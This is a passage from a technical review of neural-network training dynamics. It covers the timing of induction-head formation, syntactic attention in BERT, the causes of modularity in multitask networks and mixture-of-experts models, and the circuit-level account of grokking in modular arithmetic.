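Surprisingly, $\alpha$, the previous-token step, grows last even though the finished mechanism depends on it. An untrained attention layer averages over every position it can attend to. That average contains a little of the correct label, so the output layer can use it to reduce the loss, and $\gamma$ grows first. The first layer's average at each label also contains a trace of the item before it. That item is more diluted at later labels, which average over more positions, and this small difference is enough for $\beta$ to start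 growing. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, the gradient on $\alpha$ is strong and $\alpha$ rises quickly.

The timing proof needs further assumptions, including that only the three quantities can change and that the query always matches the last pair. The order may not hold in a full language model, where weights start at random values and heads have many other uses. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to a wider class of tasks, including tasks that take several reasoning steps.

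### A law for when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when induction heads form during training on ordinary web text. Most of their models have two layers, eight heads per layer and about 50 million weights, and they trained each on 1 billion tokens. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512, and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048.

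For each model they tracked the best prefix-matching score of any head, and fitted three straight segments to the curve: flat, rising and flat again. The emergence point is where the first segment meets the second. They then fitted a formula to the emergence points of 35 models, including six Pythia models. Measured in updates, $U$, and in tokens, $N$, it is

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000 .$$

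With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. For example, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by 23%, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by 55%.

For one of the small models, with $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the law gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens},$$

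or about 2,800 updates. Three runs with different random seeds averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens. For Pythia, with $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, it gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens},$$

or about 390 updates. If that is right, Li and Li's step-by-step run of Pythia-410M, which they analysed up to step 165, stopped less than halfway to the emergence of induction heads.

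The law fits well, but the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well. Both counts include the factor $B \times C$, which varies enormously between models and so raises the correlation. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. The formula then explains between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models Aoyama and colleagues left out.

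They also find that model size has no detectable effect, which agrees with the similar dates that Tigges and colleagues found across the Pythia family. However, every model in the fit with more than 350 million weights is a Pythia model, so the law has not been tested on large models with other settings.

### Why Pythia's induction heads have several dates

The 0.82 billion-token figure is well below the roughly 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia's checkpoints. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) also dates the transition in Pythia to about 2 billion tokens, even though it uses the same kind of prefix-matching score as the law.

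Most of this gap probably comes from how the dates are chosen. Aoyama and Wilcox take the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a threshold, while the law uses the point where the score starts to rise. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best head scores 0.02 at 0.54 billion tokens, 0.10 at 1.07 billion and 0.60 at 2.1 billion. With a threshold of 0.3, the date is 2.1 billion. Extending a straight line through the last two points back to 0.02 puts the start of the rise at about 0.9 billion.

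Pythia's widely spaced checkpoints make the difference larger, because a threshold rule dates the start to the first checkpoint past the threshold. The fitted line can place the start between two checkpoints, but nobody has observed the model at that point.

The result also depends on the measure used. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate formulas for other measures, including how accurately the model predicts the next token in a repeated random sequence. For the small model with $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the accuracy formula gives about 150 million tokens instead of 46 million. Accuracy lags because it counts only the model's first choice, so moving the right token from 50,257th place to second doesn't raise it.

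### What the training text has to contain

Aoyama and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of context length by selecting passages of web text with or without a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. They found no significant effect of repetition on the emergence point, but there were too few models to rule one out (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

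They then generated artificial text with two adjustable properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

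Across 60 models, reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.5 produces induction heads, but a frequency of 0.5 with a reliability of 0.1 does not, although both contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because copying what came next last time is a poor strategy if it is usually wrong. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

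$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

This boundary does not seem to carry over to real text. In 64-token passages of the study's web text, the frequency is about 0.17 and the average reliability about 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet they do form in models trained on these passages. A likely reason is that repetition is spread evenly over all tokens in the artificial text but unevenly in real text, where names and technical terms repeat reliably. A head can learn from these even if most other repeats are misleading.

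Aoyama and colleagues also varied the word frequencies and word categories in the underlying text. When repetition was close to the boundary, induction heads formed only if word frequencies were as skewed as in natural language and words in the same category appeared next to similar words. With plenty of repetition, induction heads formed without either property.

*Patterning* (2026) varies the training weight of tokens that complete an induction pattern. Suppressing these tokens almost entirely prevents induction heads, while giving them more weight makes the heads form sooner and score higher. Models typically form one induction head under normal training, but often three with the strongest weighting. The effect of repetition is therefore causal and does not just reflect some other difference between repetitive and varied text.

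*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searches for the individual training examples that promote induction heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-160M. The search works less well if it considers where a head attends but not what it copies, which fits with Singh and colleagues' finding that copying is a separate thing to learn. In Pythia-160M, some heads' induction scores fall while others' rise, so weakening one head may allow another to strengthen.

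### Does a longer context help or hinder?

Muşat and colleagues find that a longer context slows the formation of induction heads, whereas Aoyama and colleagues find that it reduces the number of updates needed. The two results are compatible. A longer context makes the right token harder to find among the distractors, but in real training it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. Muşat and colleagues' proof uses the average gradient over all possible data, so extra tokens per update bring no benefit and a longer context only makes the right token harder to find.

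Aoyama and colleagues see signs that the difficulty of longer contexts could outweigh their benefits in language models too. In one series with a fixed batch size of 128, induction heads seem to form later again at the longest contexts. The researchers suggest that the law may hold only until the benefits of extra tokens and repetition level off. Current models often train on contexts much longer than 2,048 tokens, which is a reason for caution in applying the law to them.

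Forming induction heads sooner doesn't always lead to a lower final loss. As the batch size rises to 64, the heads emerge after fewer updates and the final loss falls. Beyond 64, the final loss rises, probably because a fixed budget of 1 billion tokens then allows too few updates.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different kind of specialised attention is needed for grammar. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one might link verbs to their objects and another nouns to their adjectives. They measured this specialisation as the share of words for which the best head for a relation attends most strongly to the grammatically linked word.

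This share jumps at a consistent point in training, during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. The order suggests that the attention pattern supports the ability, but both could depend on a third factor.

To test this, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} s_{ij}.$$

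Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the strongest attention between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of general language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
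|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention damages the model's grammatical abilities and removes the sudden improvement on BLiMP. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling syntactic attention necessary for these abilities, because the suppressed model still scores 0.67, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of them. The penalty also discourages attention to useful words for any reason, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammatical specialisation. Promoting syntactic attention does not improve the BLiMP score and makes the other two scores much worse.

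Ending suppression early makes the attention pattern appear sooner and more strongly than in normal training, but if suppression lasts too long, the jump never happens. The worst results come from ending it at around step 6,000, when the suppressed model is going through a different sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, and that a model that has come to rely on one cannot easily switch to the other.

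The benefit of brief suppression is less certain. The duration of 3,000 steps was chosen because it gave the lowest loss of those tried, the improvement is only 0.02, and it is no longer significant after longer training.

### Human reading times after the transition

Aoyama and Wilcox asked what happens to a model after its specialised heads appear. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is surprising in context. A language model's surprisal for a word, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, therefore helps predict reading times. These predictions of reading times improve early in training and then often get worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

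Earlier research had placed this turning point at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with different batch sizes and found that the turning point moves with the point at which specialised heads form, as early as 64 million tokens in some models. This match holds in three of four reading datasets. The 2 billion figure seems to result from how Pythia was trained.

Switching off the new heads should improve a model's fit to human reading times if the heads themselves make it less like a human reader. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, it does so for one collection of reading times, and the improvement is larger for heads with higher prefix-matching scores. In other models and collections, this relationship is often weak or reversed. However, suppressing the specialised heads during training reduces the later decline in fit. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition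 changes what the model goes on to learn.

Induction heads cannot be the whole explanation, because the fit also declines in a one-layer model. Attention is evidently involved, since the fit does not decline in a model with no attention layers, but the experiments do not show which attention patterns matter or what the model learns because of them.

### Clustering heads

In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) built a transformer that represents each token as a vector of two numbers, so that every part of the model can be drawn on a flat page. The model receives 12 digits, adds only the first five, and must give the remainder when that sum is divided by 2 or 3.

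The answer doesn't depend on the order of the first five digits or on the last seven digits. The model can therefore solve the task by attending only to the first five positions and treating them alike. If the digits are all 0 or 1, it then maps every sequence to one of six points, one for each possible number of 1s among those five digits. The MLP only has to label each point as odd or even. Odonnat and colleagues call an attention head that sorts sequences this way a clustering head.

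The loss typically falls in two steps. In the illustrated run, the sequences have no clear arrangement at epoch 244 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) but have formed clusters by epoch 260. The second drop comes between about epochs 340 and 365, when the MLP learns to label the clusters. The version of the study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, also reports two-stage learning. It attributes occasional spikes in the loss to the layers that rescale the vectors, where a small change in the weights can have a large effect. A sudden change in the loss can therefore come from unstable training, without a new circuit forming.

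### Gradual parts beneath an abrupt change

Of these experiments, only those by Singh and colleagues directly show the parts of a circuit developing smoothly while the whole changes suddenly, and they show it only under clamping. In ordinary training, the parts also seem to develop abruptly. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run and gave each one perfect matching, so the remaining loss depended on how well the model could copy. That loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop, although the drop came sooner than for the parts of the circuit that take longer to learn.

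The two tests differ because matching becomes perfect at different times. Clamping makes it perfect from the start, so copying is useful immediately and improves steadily. In the normal run, copying has little effect on the loss until matching begins to work, so the gradient does little to improve it before then. The clamping results are good evidence that the change is sudden because each part's learning depends on the others, but they don't show that a nearly complete induction head grows steadily and undetected before the loss drops.

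Muşat and colleagues' model shows both gradual and abrupt change. The output and matching steps grow while the head as a whole still does not work, but the previous-token step then rises quickly. In BERT, the attention pattern jumps before the grammatical ability does, and in the clustering experiments each drop in the loss comes with a rapid change in one part of the network. The internal change in BERT and the clustering experiments is therefore better described as a series of abrupt changes than as gradual growth.

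## Controlled experiments on why networks divide into modules

Experiments on single circuits show what makes a circuit form, but not why a network would use different neurons for grammar and arithmetic when it could use the same ones for both. Researchers have proposed several reasons, but have mostly tested them in networks much smaller than a language model, such as ones that classify images or do simple arithmetic.

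### Five explanations and their predictions

Han and colleagues favour interference as the explanation for the modules in finished language models. Interference could take two forms. A model processing a detective novel may have to track motives and bullet trajectories at once, and the two kinds of information could corrupt each other if they shared neurons. During learning, an update that improves one ability could damage another that depends on the same weights. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

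A common explanation for modules in brains is that using few neurons at a time saves energy. Han and colleagues point out that this can't apply to language models, because nothing in their training penalises active neurons. A penalty on the weights could still have a similar effect, so sparsity remains a candidate explanation.

| Explanation | How modules would arise | What an experiment should find |
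|---|---|---|
| Interference | Separate neurons keep tasks from disrupting each other | More conflict between tasks increases separation, and protecting tasks in another way reduces it |
| Structure in the data | The network reproduces divisions between subjects or rules | Changing those divisions changes the modules |
| Architecture and initial weights | The untrained network already treats some inputs differently | Some division exists before training, and a different design changes it |
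| Amplified chance | Neurons that happen to help with a task early on get most of the later training for it | A new random seed groups the tasks differently |
| Sparsity pressure | A cost on connections removes those a task does not need | A stronger cost gives smaller, more separate groups |

Several of these causes could act together. The neurons in an MLP layer start out interchangeable except for their random weights, so under every explanation those weights help determine *which* neurons end up serving arithmetic. A careful test of the chance explanation therefore needs to check whether a new seed changes which *tasks* share neurons.

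Han and colleagues' six models largely agree on which pairs of tasks overlap most (an average rank correlation of 0.70), and chance is unlikely to have produced the same broad grouping in all six. However, the models are all transformers trained on similar kinds of text, so their agreement can't distinguish between the other explanations.

### Recurrent networks that learned 20 tasks

Han and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yang, Joglekar and colleagues as a precedent. It used recurrent networks, which update the same units repeatedly as input arrives. Each network learned 20 tasks adapted from animal research, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or waiting before responding. A separate input indicated which task to do.

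In a typical network, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in some of the tasks. Silencing one cluster mainly harmed performance on the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. The clusters corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks than to individual tasks, and similar clusters appeared in independently trained networks. This fits the explanation based on structure in the data, but the evidence is observational because all the networks learned the same tasks.

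Yang and colleagues then varied the networks themselves, training one for each of the 256 combinations of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on weights and four of a penalty on activity. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output, mattered most. More than 80% of the successful networks had over five clusters when the function's output could grow without limit, but about 80% had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed, when the output levelled off.

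The reason is unknown, but the result shows that a detail of the architecture can determine whether a network forms many distinct clusters. The sparsity penalties had much less effect, but this is only modest evidence against sparsity as a cause, since a penalty could make clusters more distinct without changing their number.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on tasks one after another, sometimes using a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks. With this protection, two related decision tasks shared more of their units. The interference explanation predicts this, because protecting the weights reduces the need for separate units. But the same sharing appeared in networks where only some of the connections could change, so the protected networks may have shared more units simply because they had less freedom to build separate groups.

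### Faces, objects and untrained networks

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on faces and objects. The network developed separate groups of units for the two, although nothing in its design singled out faces. Miao (2025), who retrained the network after disrupting its specialised units, reports that the separation is especially strong in the last convolutional layer.

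The researchers also replaced faces with other categories. *A computational explanation for domain specificity in the human brain*, a talk on this work, reports less separation when networks learned to recognise food or cars alongside objects. The choice of task therefore affects how far a network divides. The comparison doesn't show why, because swapping faces for cars changes both the images and the distinctions the network has to make. Face recognition may need separate units because it conflicts with object recognition, or the separation may just reflect how different faces look from everything else.

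Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the separation is what an optimised solution looks like. That is plausible, but a network that performs well with separate parts might perform equally well without them. Miao notes that it is still unclear whether the specialised units are necessary for performance.

Some sensitivity to faces can develop without any faces in the training data. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, researchers removed all images containing faces before training the network AlexNet, leaving 662,619 images in 736 categories. A classifier using the network's internal activity could still identify faces with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% after normal training. This is evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, in which a network has a face module only because it has seen faces. Features the network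 learned from other objects could still explain the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier itself probably learned from labelled faces.

Some specialisation may not require training either. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports units that respond selectively to faces in an untrained AlexNet with randomly permuted weights. Like the overlap that Li and Li measured, this shows that architecture and random weights can favour some divisions before training. But a preference for faces is not a working module, and training could discard it or build on it.

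Dividing a network into physically separate parts does not guarantee that the parts will specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied networks made of two dense halves with an adjustable number of connections between them. The halves specialise when those connections are extremely sparse, as the title of the 2021 version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, indicates. For the halves to specialise, the environment must also contain features that the network can separate.

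### A penalty that produces smaller, more separate groups

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested sparsity more directly. Their main network is an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It receives two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and learns five rules at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule has its own block of outputs, but the hidden layers have no built-in divisions. The network minimises

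$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}\mathcal{L}_r + l\,\Omega_\gamma ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the error on rule $r$, $l$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\Omega_\gamma$ adds up the average of $|w|^\gamma$ in each weight matrix.

The exponent $\gamma$ determines what happens to small weights. When $\gamma = 1$ (an L1 penalty), the pressure on a weight stays constant as the weight shrinks, so unhelpful weights end up at or very near zero. When $\gamma = 2$ (an L2 penalty), the pressure fades as the weight shrinks, so many small weights remain.

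To find the weights responsible for each rule, Shi and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they selected the quarter of weights in each matrix with the largest effect, leaving out any with practically no effect. They then kept only these weights and tested the resulting subnetwork on all five rules.

Without a penalty, these subnetworks were large and only partly preserved their own rules. With an L1 penalty at $l = 1$, they were about the same size but much more accurate. At $l = 5$, they were much smaller and performed their own rules almost as well as the full network did, but did worse on the others. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced larger, less accurate and less specialised subnetworks. Each condition had 30 runs, so this is good evidence that an L1 penalty can cause a network to divide in this way.

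Shi and colleagues also measured how strongly each weight's importance concentrates on one rule. If $p_{r,q}$ is the share of weight $q$'s importance that belongs to rule $r$, its score is

$$z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}.$$

A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The modularity score $M$ is the average of $z_q$, with more important weights counting for more.

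After 5,000 epochs without a penalty, the median $M$ was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers. At $l = 1$, it reached 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. The method counts a weight's importance for a rule as zero if the weight is outside that rule's top quarter, so $M$ would be well above zero even by chance. By a rough calculation, five unrelated lists of equally important weights would give an $M$ of about 0.5, so the networks with no penalty or a weak one share weights between rules at least as much as chance would predict. At $l = 5$, $M$ in the third layer rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to 0.88 at epoch 5,000, well above this baseline.

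The rise is largest in the layer nearest the outputs. Shi and colleagues suggest that earlier layers build features several rules can use, while later layers make the rules easier to separate. The separate output blocks probably contribute too, because pruning the connections to five blocks encourages the neurons just before them to specialise. A language model uses one vocabulary for every task, so its output has no such divisions. Shi and colleagues list the fixed outputs as a limitation of their study.

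They also tested whether the parts could work in a new arrangement by feeding the output of the addition subnetwork, together with $a$, into the multiplication subnetwork to calculate $a(a+b)$. At $l = 5$ and $l = 10$, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule without retraining. The same procedure also worked without a sparsity penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger.

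Shi and colleagues also trained a small transformer on the same five rules. It has two layers, uses vectors of length 32, and treats the two numbers as two tokens. In 23 runs, the extracted subnetworks again did better on their own rules than on the others, although the difference varied between rules. But the comparison of penalty strengths used the MLP, so the causal evidence is much weaker for transformers.

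It is also doubtful that this cause operates in ordinary pretraining. Language models usually train with weight decay, which shrinks weights in proportion to their size and so resembles the L2 penalty, which produced weaker specialisation. Some other part of pretraining could favour sparse solutions, but the effect of an L1 penalty is not evidence that it does.

### EMO and experts grouped by subject

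Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed a possible cause of modularity during the pretraining of a real language model. EMO is a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. It has 128 experts per layer, including one that is always active, and each token uses eight. In a standard model, every token can choose from all the experts. In EMO, all the tokens in a document have to choose from the same smaller pool:

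$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}K\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,\; d\Big).$$

Here $p_t$ contains the probabilities that the model's router assigns to the experts for token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the document. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability. Wang and colleagues choose $d$ at random for each document so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. They give it no subject labels and rely instead on documents usually staying on one subject.

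The experiment compared EMO with a standard model that had the same architecture and was trained on the same trillion tokens. It then tested the modules by deleting all but the experts that the router used most for each subject in a set of exam questions, and measuring the loss in accuracy.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO (points) | Accuracy lost by the standard model (points) |
|---|---|---|
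| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The rule lowers benchmark scores only slightly, if at all, when all the experts are available. EMO scores 0.4 points higher than the standard model on one of five groups of benchmarks and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four.

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts they used. In EMO, the groups matched subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. In the standard model, they matched types of word, such as prepositions and proper names. Both models were trained on the same documents, so the structure of the data was not enough to organise experts by subject without EMO's added rule, which rewards consistency within a document.

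The standard model may still have subject modules. Zhou and colleagues found neurons specialised for particular kinds of text in OLMoE, spread across experts that also serve other kinds. Deleting whole experts from such a model would remove useful neurons along with irrelevant ones. EMO's rule clearly changes whether the modules line up with experts, which makes it possible to use one module without the rest, but whether it also changes how individual neurons specialise is a separate question.

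Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to a standard model that had already been pretrained. The model showed signs of modularity, but training with the rule from the start worked better. An early start may help because experts have not yet specialised in other ways, or because it allows more training under the rule. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to apply the rule for the same number of tokens, early in one model's training and late in another's.

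EMO therefore shows that a pressure towards modules can produce them at a realistic scale. Ordinary pretraining doesn't include this pressure, yet OLMoE's neurons still separated by kind of text, so something else must have caused that separation.

### The evidence for interference

Interference is a more plausible cause in ordinary pretraining, because it could occur in any model that learns many tasks with shared weights. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* found that recurrent networks become more modular when they learn several tasks than when they learn one. The interference explanation predicts this, but so does the data explanation, since several tasks also contain more structure to reproduce.

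Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times the weight of the others during training and compared the network with one trained on equal weights. Emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved accuracy on the chosen rule but reduced average accuracy on the others, and the subnetworks were much less specialised. This would be expected if poorly separated rules interfere with each other. However, the researchers varied the emphasis and not the separation, so a third factor could have affected both specialisation and accuracy. Emphasising $a+b$ fits neither pattern, because it reduced accuracy on that rule as well as on the others.

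For language models, Han and colleagues suggest that interference may be enough to produce modules, but they did not vary it. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text from the same initial weights, removing from one model's updates the part that harms performance on other kinds of text. If interference during learning causes modules, that model should end up with less separation between its neurons. Interference during processing would need a different test, such as varying how often a single passage requires several kinds of reasoning while keeping the total amount of each kind the same.

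## Grokking in small models

Most of the abrupt changes described so far are visible in the training loss. In grokking, the training loss is already very low when test performance jumps, so it gives little sign of the change. The tasks and networks in grokking studies are simple enough that researchers have worked out a whole circuit and measured its growth from the start of training.

### Completing a division table

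Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in transformers trained to complete arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022). One table was for division modulo 97, where the answer to $x/y$ is the number from 0 to 96 that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, ignoring multiples of 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn how the numbers relate from the equations in its training data.

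The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, since $y$ can't be zero. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights (not counting token vectors) on a random half of them and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. With the study's usual batches of 512 equations, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the same 4,656 training equations.

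The researchers left weight decay out of this run to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used it, and they found that networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes.

The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks were trained on 25–30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, shrinking the training set by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose more closely together. Very long delays are therefore typical of networks that have barely enough data to generalise.

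### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after grokking. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch.

The network adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency $k$ and modulus $p$, it represents the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The attention and MLP layers then combine two numbers using trigonometric identities such as

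$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The output layer compares the result with every possible answer $c$, giving each one a logit of approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, because $a+b-c$ is then a multiple of $p$.

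For example, take $p=5$, $a=3$, $b=4$ and the single frequency $k=1$. The correct answer is $7 \bmod 5 = 2$. For $c=2$, the score is $\cos(2\pi \times 5/5) = 1$. For $c=3$, it is $\cos(2\pi \times 4/5) \approx 0.31$. The score is also about 0.31 for $c=1$, and about −0.81 for $c=0$ and $c=4$.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one, which scores 1. At frequency $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At $k=35$, the same error scores −0.990, so adding the two waves makes the correct answer stand out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

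Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. Removing all frequencies except these five from the logits reduced the loss by 70%, so the five are sufficient. Removing the directions in the MLP's output that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Few proposed circuits in language models pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity this clearly. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same method with other sets of three or four frequencies.

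### A circuit that grows before test accuracy jumps

Knowing the finished circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the addition circuit improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this removal should hardly affect them. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts to rely on the circuit instead of memory.

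The two measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network gradually shifts from memorisation to the addition circuit, although its training and test losses hardly change. The test loss stays high because the memorising components still contribute wrong answers on unseen pairs. The test loss drops once the circuit is strong enough and weight decay removes those components.

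Here, a circuit grows steadily during an ordinary training run while the behaviour it supports stays poor. The growth starts thousands of epochs before the test loss begins to drop, though it isn't perfectly even, since the restricted loss changes slope when that drop begins. The clamping experiments could not provide this kind of evidence for induction heads.

These progress measures cannot yet forecast grokking, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from a trained network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A variant that takes the largest excluded loss over all 56 possible frequencies gives similar curves without requiring the final frequencies. It still requires knowing the algorithm the network learns, and neither version predicts when grokking will occur.

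### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and then more steeply during cleanup, which led Nanda and colleagues to suspect that weight decay drives both. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why it would favour the circuit that generalises. The network minimises

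$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits reduce the prediction loss by making the network more confident, but they require larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one.

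A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a circuit that adds correctly needs no change. With very few examples, the memorising circuit needs smaller weights than the adding circuit, but above some critical dataset size it needs larger ones.

Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up relying on, but not why generalisation is delayed. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues also require the generalising circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. In their simple simulation, the delay disappears if both circuits learn at the same speed. They leave open why the generalising circuit develops more slowly in real networks.

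The theory makes several predictions, which they tested mainly on addition modulo 113:

- Networks that memorised random answers needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, while networks that used the addition circuit did not. This matches the theory, although efficiency varied considerably between random seeds.
- A network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Test accuracy did fall from high to near zero around a particular dataset size, and that size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The same thing happened on other tasks.
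- Near the critical size, the two circuits might end up sharing the output, so that test accuracy improves late but only partly. This is semi-grokking. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, including one with 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. Removing some training examples, without adding new ones, is enough to make the network lose a rule it has already learned. Semi-grokking is weaker support because it was rare and the theory was also compatible with one circuit dominating completely.

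An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues seems to contradict the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical size. With a modulus of 53, their networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. The networks with the weaker setting may have needed more training time.

The sharp fall around the critical size is a phase transition only in a loose sense. Wang (2026) applies a physics-style test across network sizes in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, but mainly on a task with no separate test examples.

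### From fixed features to learned features

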